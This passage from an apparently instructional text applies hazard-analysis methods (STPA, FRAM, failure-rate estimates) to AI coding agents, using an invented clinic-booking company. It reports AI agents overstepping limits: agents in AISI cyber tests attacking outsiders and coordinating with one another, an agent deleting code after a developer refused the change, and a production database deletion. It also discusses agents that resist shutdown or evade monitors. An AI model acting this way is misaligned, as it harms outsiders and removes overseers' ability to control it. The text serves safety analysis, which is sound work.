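AISI had given the agents open internet access to download tools, and had switched off the model developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do. Both were common practice in such tests. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, since this had not seemed necessary with models that developers had trained to behave well. In a number of runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe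 that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Agents also overstepped in some runs where the instructions were correct, so the faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour.

Also, no one was watching the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour.

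Leveson's approach suits this case well. The internet connection worked as AISI intended and no agent broke out of its isolated environment, but the people in charge were relying on outdated assumptions about what models would do and had no live information to correct those assumptions. Reason's model better shows how lucky the outcome was, because the barriers that held were outside AISI. One was the maintainer, and another was a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. An analyst who modelled only the institute could not have counted on either of them.

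AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most of its testing by the start of October. By then, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs them. None of these remedies depends on repairing the model. Later that month AISI (2026) stated the principle behind them, that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

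Unlike the GitHub complaints, the record of this incident includes runs without unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) and in one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 21% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a fresh run goes wrong, even under the same conditions, because one bad run could make the next more likely. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

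Models had also reached real systems because of a simple misconfiguration. Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the open internet. To find other cases, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A company with complete logs can therefore learn much more than an outsider, but it will still miss anything that its search terms or reviewing model fail to detect.

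AISI's researchers also investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, by replaying the situation in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

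An agent's own explanation of an accident calls for caution. Crane emphasised that his agent "confessed in writing", and Al Hasan and Biswas quote an agent admitting that it "was taking shortcuts". Such statements may be accurate, but a language model can write a convincing confession without reliable access to what caused its earlier action, so the log of commands is better evidence.

### From incidents to hazards

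Incident reports mostly describe what an agent did, but a hazard is a state of the system. To identify the hazard behind an incident, an analyst can set aside the names and the particular sequence of events and ask what had to be true beforehand for the damage to be possible. The analyst can then check whether the same condition exists in their own system.

In 2025, for example, a Claude Code user complained about how the agent had investigated an authorisation error. The agent searched the user's machine for credentials, found secrets in a configuration file and put them into a command, which exposed them in an outside service's logs. Al Hasan and Biswas count this as a leak, and PocketOS suffered a deletion, so most databases would put the two cases under different headings. But both were possible because, in each case, the agent could read credentials it did not need for its task. An analyst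 who had noticed this in the earlier complaint could have searched PocketOS's code for tokens before April 2026.

The incidents suggest conditions that could cause the fictional company's two hazards: the removal of live data and the lack of a usable copy.

| Incident | Condition to look for at the company | Hazard it could bring about |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The agent can read a credential that opens both the live database and the backup. | Both |
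| The username filter | The agent can carry out a change after the supervisor refuses it. | Live data removed |
| The outdated notes | The agent plans changes from a description of the database that nobody keeps current. | Live data removed |
| The change that the agent had not reversed | The supervisor learns what the agent did only from the agent's summary. | No usable copy, if nobody notices a deletion until every backup lacks the data |

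The company can check each condition without waiting for an accident. To test the second, an engineer could refuse a harmless change in a test environment and see whether it goes ahead anyway. One credible incident is enough to put a condition on the list. The company should not rank conditions by the number of similar reports, because that number depends heavily on who uses the tool and who complains.

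The analyst also has to add conditions that incident records tend to miss. For instance, an agent might write slightly wrong appointment times into the clinics' records for months. Nobody would see a deletion, the backups would copy the errors, and perhaps no one would ever complain.

The AISI incident doesn't fit the table at all, because none of the company's data would be at risk if its agent harassed a stranger on the internet. If the agent has open internet access, the company must decide whether harm to outsiders belongs on its list of losses.

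## Finding unsafe commands and approvals with STPA

The invented company took four conditions to check from the incident records, and each had already caused trouble somewhere else. An analyst can look for dangers that nobody has reported yet with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), going through the commands in a system one at a time and working out when each would be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide the work into four steps: name the losses and hazards, map who controls what, list the commands that could cause a hazard, and explain why anyone would give them. Approvals, refusals and an agent's instructions to a database all count as commands.

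### Losses and hazards

The company has already done most of the first step. It has identified one loss, the permanent loss of customer data, and two hazards, the unrequested removal of live customer data (H1) and the lack of a usable copy (H2). Leveson and Thomas say the description of each hazard should include the system, its dangerous condition and the losses that can follow. They warn against using the word "unsafe" in the description because it doesn't specify the danger, and they suggest listing no more than seven to ten hazards.

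The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint, such as "no change may remove live data that nobody asked to remove". Leveson and Thomas add constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway, such as "if a change does remove such data, somebody must notice while a good copy still exists". Writing this second constraint down shows that the company has no arrangement for noticing. The checker and the supervisor can stop a deletion and the backup can reverse one, but nobody will restore a backup unless they know that something is missing.

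### The control structure

In the second step, the analyst maps the control structure, with commands going down the map and information coming back up. The company's map has five levels:

- Management sets the review policy, the deadlines and the checker's rules. It receives a monthly report on incidents and finished work.
- The supervisor gives the agent its tasks, answers approval prompts and can halt the agent. Each prompt shows the text of the proposed change and the agent's summary of its purpose.
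- The checker blocks a change or passes it on to the supervisor. It receives the text of the change but no information about the records affected.
- The agent writes the changes and runs those that the supervisor approves. It reads error messages and a written description of the database.
- The production system carries out the changes, copies the live database to the backup, and reports whether each change ran without an error.

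Sometimes drawing the map is enough to reveal a flaw. According to Leveson and Thomas, somebody may have a command but lack the information to use it well, or have the information but no power to act. The company's supervisor has to judge deletions without seeing which records they would delete. When the supervisor refuses a change, nobody tells the people who write the checker's rules, so the checker will allow the same sort of change again. Nobody finds out whether the backup can be restored until they need it.

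A line on the map means only that somebody can send a command. Leveson and Thomas stress that the command may not be obeyed. For example, the developer who answered "no" to the change in the username filter could send commands to the agent, but it deleted the code anyway.

Every controller, human or machine, acts on a picture of the thing it controls, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model. In software, this may be a few stored values. In their example, the Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as the craft touched down. Sensors in the legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded, so the software registered a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew the sensors did this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements.

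### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

An unsafe control action is a command that will lead to a hazard in particular circumstances if everything else goes as badly as it can. A command can be unsafe because a controller withholds it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The table applies these four possibilities to two of the company's controllers.

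| | The agent issuing a change | The supervisor approving or halting |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent does not restart the backup after pausing it for maintenance. (H2) | The supervisor does not approve a repair while the backup is broken. (H2) |
| Given | The agent issues a deletion when its list includes active customers. (H1) | The supervisor approves a deletion when its list includes active customers. (H1) |
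| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent deletes an old table before copying its records to the new one. (H1) | The supervisor halts the agent after it has deleted active customers. (H1) |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent continues a clean-up job after removing the last test account. (H1) | The supervisor lifts a halt before anybody knows why the agent was deleting active customers. (H1) |

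Refusing a change can be unsafe, as the first entry for the supervisor shows, but this is easy to overlook because refusing seems cautious. A company that tells its supervisors to refuse whenever they are in doubt could leave its backup broken for weeks. Halting can also do damage. Carlucci and colleagues list a scenario in which a halt interrupts a job between its destructive and constructive phases, for example after the agent has emptied a table but before it has refilled it.

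Each entry has to give the true circumstances. "The supervisor approves a deletion that they believe is harmless" would be wrong, because it leaves out what makes the approval dangerous and instead gives the supervisor's mistaken belief, a cause that the analysis covers later. The analyst also can't remove an entry just because a safeguard exists. The agent's dangerous deletion stays on the list even though the checker might block it, because Leveson and Thomas intend STPA as a worst-case method. An event tree, by contrast, would account for the deletions the checker stops.

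Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds as "provably complete". Even if the list of kinds is complete, an analyst can still forget a command or fail to think of the circumstances in which it is dangerous.

The analyst can also turn each entry into a constraint, such as "The supervisor must not approve a deletion when its list includes active customers." This constraint is reasonable but of little use to a supervisor who can't see the list. To get something more practical, the analyst has to find out why the supervisor might break it.

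### Tracing two entries to their causes

Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons for an unsafe control action. The controller may have broken down, its way of making decisions may be flawed, another controller may have given it an unsafe command, or its picture of the system may be wrong. The analyst must also consider cases where the controller gives the right command but something stops it from taking effect.

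Suppose the supervisor approves the deletion of active customers. The supervisor would probably have to believe that the list contained only test accounts. There are several ways to arrive at that belief:

- The necessary information is missing. The prompt shows a command and the summary "remove test accounts", but none of the records.
- The information is wrong, because the agent wrote its summary from an outdated description of the database.
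- The information is out of date. The list was correct when the agent prepared it, but a clinic has since begun taking real bookings on a trial account.
- The information is correct, but the supervisor misreads it. The prompt gives the number of accounts as 412, which looks normal because last month's clean-up was about the same size.

The supervisor may also use a poor rule for deciding, such as approving whatever the checker allows. This rule would seem reasonable to someone who wrongly assumed that the checker examined the records.

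Leveson explains the operators' behaviour before the Moerdijk explosion in a similar way. They added heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly. Nobody had told them how fast the temperature was rising, and they took the alarms for a normal part of starting up. Telling them to be more careful would not have given them this information. For the same reason, the company would do better to change the prompt than to remind the supervisor of the rule. The prompt should take the list of records directly from the live database, because a supervisor who relies on the agent's summary is checking the agent's work against the agent's own account of it.

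The other entry to trace is the halt that comes after the deletion. The production system may correctly report that the deletion ran without an error, and the supervisor hears nothing more until a clinic telephones that afternoon. Or the supervisor may notice at once but need permission to stop work on a live system from a manager who is in a meeting. The supervisor may also halt the agent immediately without stopping the deletion, because the language model stops writing but the database continues to carry out an instruction it has already accepted.

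### When the halt comes too late

Carlucci and colleagues found the same problem when they analysed their generic AI developer and its coding agent. They built this imaginary company from public documents, mainly Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and filled the gaps with assumptions. It is fairly well protected, with restricted environments for at least some agents, automated monitoring, and human review before the agent's code joins the shared code. They used STPA and two other methods to find what could still go wrong. With one, FRAM, they studied how oversight weakens through ordinary work, and with the other they found safety duties that the public documents assign to nobody in particular.

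Carlucci and colleagues' STPA map has three controllers, which are a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. The engineer can instruct the agent by chat, change its permissions or shut down a running copy of it. The safety team can also shut down a running copy, or replace the agent's output with that of a more trusted model. The agent writes code and runs commands on the computer. From these seven control actions, Carlucci and colleagues derived 22 unsafe ones, none of which was of the fourth kind.

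The one they discuss most fully is a shutdown by the safety team after the agent has already produced harmful output. They give two main explanations. In one, the team sees the danger but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In the other, a warning waits in a queue or gets lost on the way to the team. Their full list adds two causes. The warning may be buried among routine messages, or automated systems may already have picked up the harmful output by the time the shutdown arrives. The monitor and the shutdown command could both work as designed in all four cases, so a fault tree with only "monitor fails" and "shutdown fails" would miss them.

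The delays can be long compared with how quickly an agent acts. In the documents Carlucci and colleagues used, Anthropic and OpenAI described checking an agent's work after a session had ended. The researchers found only one specified review delay, about 30 minutes from the end of an interaction, and some of the tasks lasted hours or a whole day.

Even a fast halt can come too late. The deletion at PocketOS took about nine seconds. Suppose a company needs 30 seconds to stop an agent after a halt order. If someone gave the order as such a deletion began, the agent would stop about 21 seconds after the data was gone. In practice, a person would also need time to notice the deletion and decide what to do.

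The invented company therefore shouldn't count a halt as a barrier against a single quick deletion. A halt is more useful when harm builds up over many actions. In the AI Security Institute's incident, the institute took three days to notice the agents' behaviour and less than an hour to stop all the runs, so quicker detection would have helped far more than a quicker stop.

Carlucci and colleagues turn the problem into a constraint that the company must be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the agent can carry it out. If it can't, it must slow the agent down or hold back the agent's output until the overseers have caught up. For instance, the invented company could delay every approved deletion by an hour. This would give the supervisor time to reconsider, but it would help only if new information was likely to arrive within that hour.

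### Prompts for causes specific to AI

An analyst who is used to valves or aircraft brakes may not think of the ways an AI system can undermine the person controlling it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a table of prompts for the fourth step of STPA. The prompts come from considering how the characteristics of AI could make each part go wrong in a simple arrangement where people control a process that contains an AI system.

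Some of their prompts concern the gap between an AI system and the person in charge of it, since the system may process information much faster and have broader knowledge. Another concerns the system's value, which can make an organisation dependent on it. At the invented company, nobody might remember after two years how to maintain the database without the agent. A manager might then hesitate to halt the agent and do so too late, even with good alerts and procedures.

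They also consider an AI system whose goals differ from those its designers intended, and which obeys commands only when they do not conflict with its goals. In the company's case, the analyst should therefore not assume that the agent will cooperate with its own shutdown. If the halt is only a message asking the agent to stop, it could fail when the supervisor most needs it. Revoking the agent's access to the database would be more reliable.

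Barrett and colleagues expect commands with the wrong timing or duration to be especially hard to prevent, because people and AI systems can work at very different speeds. Their study covers only the operation of a simple system and excludes groups of agents working together. They also point out that no hazard analysis method, including STPA, can guarantee finding every hazard. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both this study and the one by Carlucci and colleagues, so the two studies' agreement about timing is weaker support than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

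### How well it works

Most of the evidence comes from other industries. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a joint evaluation by specialists from the US, European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA. The participants learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard safety process. They then compared their results with problems found in service, which they had not known about beforehand.

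They found real flaws in design, requirements and operation that independent teams using established methods had overlooked. In the survey that followed, more than two-thirds of those who answered each question agreed on the answer. All of them thought STPA was a stronger way to identify assumptions about human behaviour and automation. Most believed it would have caught the automation and human-factors problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, although those problems were already well known by the time of the survey.

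The evaluation was small. About 20 people from the US Federal Aviation Administration took part, along with experts from the other bodies, and they did not apply STPA to a full certification project. None of the agencies took an official position. The evaluation's first author, John Thomas, also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*.

Thomas and Van Houdt summarise a more impressive case from Rolls-Royce, because it involved a prediction. Engineers applied STPA to an engine control system that had already passed its safety assessment and two years of flight tests, and found 30 additional causes of unsafe behaviour. On two occasions, both engines shut down unexpectedly on other aircraft whose systems had the same intended functions but were developed without STPA. The shutdowns happened in the way the analysis had predicted. The account relies partly on Thomas's own earlier work.

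Leveson writes that very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP exist and that many of the published ones are poor. She considers a 2022 study of a fertilizer plant the best. An expert HAZOP team had examined the plant before it opened and recommended 436 actions, but missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire then analysed the same system with less than half the people and time. It found the causes of the fire and the changes that would have prevented it.

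This is a good result for STPA, but the choice of plant favoured it. The researchers picked a system in which HAZOP had already missed something important, so HAZOP could not outperform STPA on that point. The aviation exercise has a similar weakness, because the standard methods had already overlooked the problems the participants were trying to find. A fairer test would include systems chosen without regard to which method had failed on them, and would also count false alarms.

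The closest case to the invented company is a pilot at Google, which *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes second-hand. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in Google's services, and doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot was about service reliability, and none of these cases tested STPA on an AI agent. Carlucci and colleagues did apply STPA to an agent, but they had no internal data to check the hazards they identified against.

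### Disagreement, long lists and ranking

Two competent analysts can produce different maps of the same company. One might draw the backup as a separate controller and discover that it copies deletions too, while the other might treat it as part of the production system and never think about it. Carlucci and colleagues reply that STPA still requires judgement but lets others inspect it. Because each unsafe control action refers to a hazard and each hazard to a loss, a reviewer can see where they disagree with the analyst. Leveson and Thomas add that some mistakes in the map matter little. For example, an analyst who mislabels a command as information will usually find the same danger in the fourth step, which covers missing and late information.

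Neither reply helps with a command that the analyst left off the map. The company could ask a second person to draw the map independently and then compare the two. Thomas and Van Houdt say a team also needs an expert facilitator, typically someone with years of experience leading large STPA projects. A small company is unlikely to have one. Leveson blames inexperienced STPA teams for some of the weak published comparisons. She may be right, but a method is hard to test if its supporters can blame every poor result on the people who used it.

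The lists also grow quickly. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate possible causes for their 22 unsafe control actions, and got about 250 scenarios for a map with only three controllers. They found these too detailed to work with, so they had a second copy of the model group them into general types, 35 of which appear in the published table. The shorter list is easier to review, but an engineer learns much less from "feedback missing or delayed" than from "the alert waits in a queue until Monday". Carlucci and colleagues also warn that using a language model can skew which scenarios get considered. Leveson and Thomas would control the length by starting with a simple map and adding detail only where needed. For the company, that probably means analysing the deletion and backup commands in full first and routine display changes later.

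An STPA list doesn't show which scenario is most likely, which is its most serious limitation for a manager with a small budget. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results by the losses they could cause, which works well when one command could kill somebody and another could only delay a flight. The invented company's analysis has only one loss, so this method ranks every entry in its table equally. To decide between them, the company must find out how often the agent issues a dangerous deletion and how often the supervisor approves one.

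## Finding how oversight weakens over time with FRAM

As working habits change, a supervisor can become more or less likely to approve a dangerous deletion, even if nobody makes an obvious mistake. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) is a way to look for such changes. It is part of a longer argument about how organisations that seem to be working normally have accidents.

### Drifting towards the limit

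Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes everyday work as movement inside a space with three edges. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first edge, employees have more work than they will accept beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers press for lower costs and employees look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures move the work towards the edge of safety. Written rules don't prevent this, because nobody follows them to the letter. Rasmussen gives the example of civil servants, who can go on strike by following all of their rules.

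The edge of safe operation is hard to see when there are several barriers. If a supervisor stops reading approval prompts carefully, probably nothing happens that day, because the checker blocks some dangerous changes and the company can reverse others from the backup. The supervisor gets more done, and the people who look after the checker and the backup don't find out that the review has weakened. Rasmussen concludes that layers of defence tend to decay when cost pressure dominates, and that how far one person can safely go towards that edge depends on what everyone else has already done.

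One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Extra equipment and overloaded trucks had made the ship less stable. Its managers had transferred it to Zeebrugge and were pressing for speed, and the docking procedure had changed. People in different departments were each trying to save time or money, and none of them could see how all the changes combined. Rasmussen thinks that if somebody had prevented the final mistake, another would probably have sunk the ship later.

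That last claim is difficult to test because Rasmussen relied on accident investigations, and nobody investigates the ferry companies that took the same shortcuts and never lost a ship. His advice about remedies is easier to use. A safety campaign works only while managers keep it up, and people tend to use up any extra safety margin by working faster or closer to the limit. He would rather show people where the limit is and let them practise working near it.

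### Accidents in normal operation

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a more pessimistic theory after Three Mile Island. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* attributes that accident to four interacting failures. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together they produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

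Perrow thought such accidents were rare but inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads before anybody can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but easy to understand. Nuclear plants have both properties. Perrow argued that society should abandon, scale back or completely redesign any such system that could kill hundreds of people at once. He attributed Bhopal and Chernobyl to large, avoidable mistakes rather than to these two properties, whereas Rasmussen counted both as cases of drift.

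The best-known reply came from researchers who studied hazardous organisations with very good safety records. According to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, La Porte and Consolini drew on fieldwork in US air traffic control, on Navy aircraft carriers and at an electricity company with a nuclear plant. All were far more reliable than organisation theory would predict. Dulac, Marais and Leveson object in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that these systems are neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. The objection applies better to air traffic control than to a nuclear plant.

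Dulac and colleagues' own reply is stronger. They say Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. Designers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling, and they can limit the damage from an accident without foreseeing every cause, as lifeboats do. For instance, if the invented company's backup copies every deletion within seconds, a second backup that runs a week behind would loosen the coupling and give people time to notice the deletion.

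### Functions, aspects and couplings

Perrow's accidents require several failures, but *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018) argues that an accident may not require any, because work goes well and badly for much the same reasons. Instructions never cover everything, and people are usually short of time or information, so they adjust what they do. Their adjustments are approximate and nearly always good enough. Occasionally several of them coincide and amplify each other, and the effect is out of proportion to any one of them. Erik Hollnagel, who created FRAM, calls this functional resonance, by analogy with physics, where small pushes at the right moments can produce a very large swing.

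The analyst first describes how the work is done when it goes well. The description consists of functions, which are activities that somebody or something must carry out, such as "to review a change". Each function has up to six aspects.

| Aspect | Meaning | For "to review a change" at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | The approval prompt |
| Output | The result | An approval or a refusal |
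| Precondition | What must be true before the function starts | The last backup succeeded. |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up while it runs | The supervisor's attention |
| Control | What guides or regulates the function | The review policy |
| Time | When or how long the function should run | The release deadline |

Two functions are coupled when the output of one is an aspect of the other. The review policy, for example, is the output of "to set the rules", which the managers perform. Hollnagel requires every aspect in the main part of the model to come from some function, so the analyst has to ask who produces each one. At the company, nobody tells the supervisor whether the last backup succeeded, so the supervisor has been approving deletions without knowing whether the company could undo them.

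Hollnagel keeps the model from growing forever by distinguishing foreground functions, whose variation the analyst studies, from background functions, which the analyst assumes to be constant. The choice depends on the period under study. The review policy probably won't change during one afternoon, so "to set the rules" can stay in the background when studying that afternoon, but it belongs in the foreground of a two-year study.

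Next, the analyst describes how each output varies. It can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. An acceptable output is usable, but the person who receives it has to make some adjustment. This may make their own output less precise, and the variation can build up from one function to the next. It can also shrink, for example when a careful reviewer sends back a vague request. The analyst traces these effects through a particular scenario and recommends ways to dampen the harmful ones.

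Carlucci and colleagues modelled their generic AI developer in FRAM using four foreground functions: a developer assigns the work, the agent writes the code, a reviewer and automated tests decide whether to merge it, and a team monitors the agent. Two background functions provide the infrastructure and the policies. They then asked what would happen if several functions delivered merely acceptable work at the same time, and identified four patterns in which oversight could weaken without any control failing.

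### Controls that loosen together

Policies govern all four foreground functions, so a policy change can weaken several controls at once. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that, over months, managers grant exceptions to the agent's permissions, analysts remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the review requirements stay the same while the amount of code to review grows. Each decision has a reason, but the reasons are similar (productivity, too many alerts, growing trust), so the controls loosen together. A mistake that gets past one control is then more likely to get past the rest.

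At the invented company, it might happen like this. In February, the checker keeps blocking a nightly job that clears temporary tables, so a manager adds an exception for them. By May, the supervisor has approved the same job dozens of times and reads only the agent's summary. In July, the company starts keeping backups for seven days instead of thirty, because storage is expensive and nobody has ever asked for an older copy. In October, an engineer short of time puts a new clinic's bookings in a temporary table, meaning to move them on Monday, but then falls ill. The nightly job deletes them. The exception lets the deletion through, and the supervisor approves it as usual. The clinic opens two weeks later and finds it has no bookings, but the last good backup has already expired.

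A manager who looked at these decisions one at a time would probably have agreed with all of them, but the couplings caused trouble. The exception made the supervisor's review more important, but nobody told the supervisor about it. The shorter backup period meant that clinics had to notice missing data within a week, but nobody told them. The company could dampen both effects by marking prompts that the checker let through under an exception, and by keeping backups for longer than a clinic is likely to take to notice a loss.

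If each of the three barriers came to miss twice as large a share of the destructive changes that reach it, the company would lose data eight times as often (2 × 2 × 2). Someone who inspected any one barrier would see only that its miss rate had doubled.

### Permission settings in Claude Code

Claude Code users can loosen one such control, the approval prompt, by creating an allow-rule, which lets the agent run certain shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had created one by June 2026, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. For 5%, the rule allowed any shell command. Another 43% had allowed all commands to an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive, because the agent can write a Python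 program to do nearly anything. 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The option that turns the prompts off is called "dangerously-skip-permissions", and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes using it as unsafe in most situations.

The interpreter rules look very much like Rasmussen's drift. A developer who is tired of approving harmless scripts creates a rule to save effort, and may not realise how much else it permits. An analyst also can't assume that approval prompts are active because the product offers them. Somebody had already switched them off in a quarter of these sessions, so a fault tree with the event "supervisor approves a dangerous command" would include a barrier that was no longer there.

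But the figures don't show that oversight became less effective. They cover only one kind of control, and the pattern requires several to loosen together. They also leave out how many of these users worked in an isolated environment where a bad command could do little harm, and whether users with broad rules had more accidents. The share may have grown both because existing users relaxed and because new users arrived with permissive habits. At that pace, every user would have had a rule within a year, so the growth could not have continued for long.

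An earlier Anthropic study compared users by experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. This is closer to evidence of drift, though people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them may have been watching the whole task instead of approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes this increase as small.

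Anthropic published the permission figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with a checker called auto mode. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several plans since August 2026. It ignores the broadest allow-rules, including the interpreter rules, but leaves them in the user's settings. If the user switches to another mode, these rules apply again, perhaps months after the user has forgotten them.

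### Upgrades, agent-written standards and anchored reviewers

Oversight can also weaken suddenly when a company upgrades the model, because the agent's behaviour changes while the monitoring is still tuned to the old model. Carlucci and colleagues say this could happen when employees get a new model before the company has finished testing it or updated the monitoring. The AI Security Institute had a similar problem in July 2026, when it was still relying on a judgement about open internet access that it had made with earlier models.

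Another pattern is a loop in which the agent writes code, the company merges it, and the agent uses the merged code as a guide for its next task. After some months, much of the code, documentation and tests reflects the agent's judgement, and reviewers use these to decide what looks normal. If the agent has a consistent bias, the tests that should catch it may share it. At the invented company, the agent might treat any clinic with no bookings for 90 days as closed, and write that rule into the database description and the tests. A supervisor who checked a deletion against the description would conclude that it was correct, even if the clinic was still open.

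In the remaining pattern, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code tends to check whether the two match, and is less likely to ask whether the code should do that at all. Carlucci and colleagues stress that time pressure is not the cause, so giving the reviewer more time would not necessarily help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which people agreed with an AI system's decision more often if they saw it before forming their own. It also cites a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. That assumption is riskier when the agent also wrote the tests. The company could show the supervisor the affected records before the agent's explanation.

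### The limits of FRAM

Hollnagel intended FRAM for work as people actually do it, which may differ from how managers imagine it, so analysts usually have to interview people and visit the workplace. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, so their patterns are hypotheses about what could happen. A language model suggested some of the candidate patterns. They rejected two that they had developed, one because it was unrealistic under the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. But at the invented company, an analyst can sit beside the supervisor for a week. The supervisor will probably read the prompts more carefully that week, so the analyst should also look at older logs.

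FRAM doesn't produce probabilities either. Functional Resonance's *STRENGTHS & WEAKNESSES*, on the method's official website, says that researchers have added numbers in various ways but that none is a standard part of the method. Slater and Hill's *An “intelligent” FMV (Fram Model Visualiser)* describes software for estimating the probabilities of outcomes from a FRAM model. Without numbers, it is hard to know whether to worry about the story of the temporary table, because dozens of other stories are plausible too. The company could use FRAM to decide which miss probabilities to measure again and when.

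Hollnagel also claims that the method ensures a complete model wherever the analyst starts, but the model is complete only in the sense that every aspect in it connects to another function. If nobody thinks to include how long the company keeps its backups, nothing in the diagram will show that it is missing.

FRAM's assumption that technology varies little is its poorest fit with AI agents, and Carlucci and colleagues had to drop it. They describe an agent's output as varying about as much and as quickly as a person's, but produced at the speed and scale of a machine, without a person's sense of the situation or accountability to colleagues. Reviewers may also see less need to examine work that arrives so fast. FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job, so it is unsuitable for an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

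An analyst can avoid the assumption about technology by treating the agent as a foreground function and describing its variation as they would a person's. A single run shows very little about that variation, so the analyst has to give the agent the same job many times and record how often the result would do harm.

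## Estimating how often the agent fails

The invented company's figure of ten destructive proposals a year depends on a rate of 1 in 1,000. Engineers calculated that rate by counting the destructive actions in the agent's log and dividing by the total. The result depends on what they counted, and a rate this low is based on very few events.

### What the probability refers to

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chances to fail, so it is easy to misread if it's unclear what counts as a chance. For example, Anthropic re-graded Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, but only those that its safety system had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate among all sessions is probably far lower, but these figures don't show how much lower.

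The definition of a failure matters just as much. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared models on 9,000 answers each. GPT-OSS wrote gibberish in 6.1% of its answers. Gemma almost never did, but it failed to refuse in 14.1% of its answers. The comparison therefore depended on whether gibberish counted as a failure.

In older engineering fields, reliability means the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this definition doesn't transfer directly to AI agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, it receives requests that nobody foresaw, and the software around it keeps changing.

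The company can mostly avoid these problems because its question is narrower. It counts one kind of failure, its log shows what its engineers ask for, and it can record which model version, instructions and tools the agent was using. It should also count the proposals that the checker or the supervisor stopped. If it counted only the deletions that went through, its failure rate would already include the effect of the barriers, and multiplying by their miss probabilities would count that effect twice.

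### From one action to a year

If each action is destructive with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n actions include at least one destructive proposal is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.001, the company gets these results:

| Period | Actions | Expected destructive proposals | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session with the agent | 10 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| A working day | 40 | 0.04 | 3.9% |
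| A working week | 200 | 0.2 | 18.1% |
| A quarter | 2,500 | 2.5 | 91.8% |
| A year | 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

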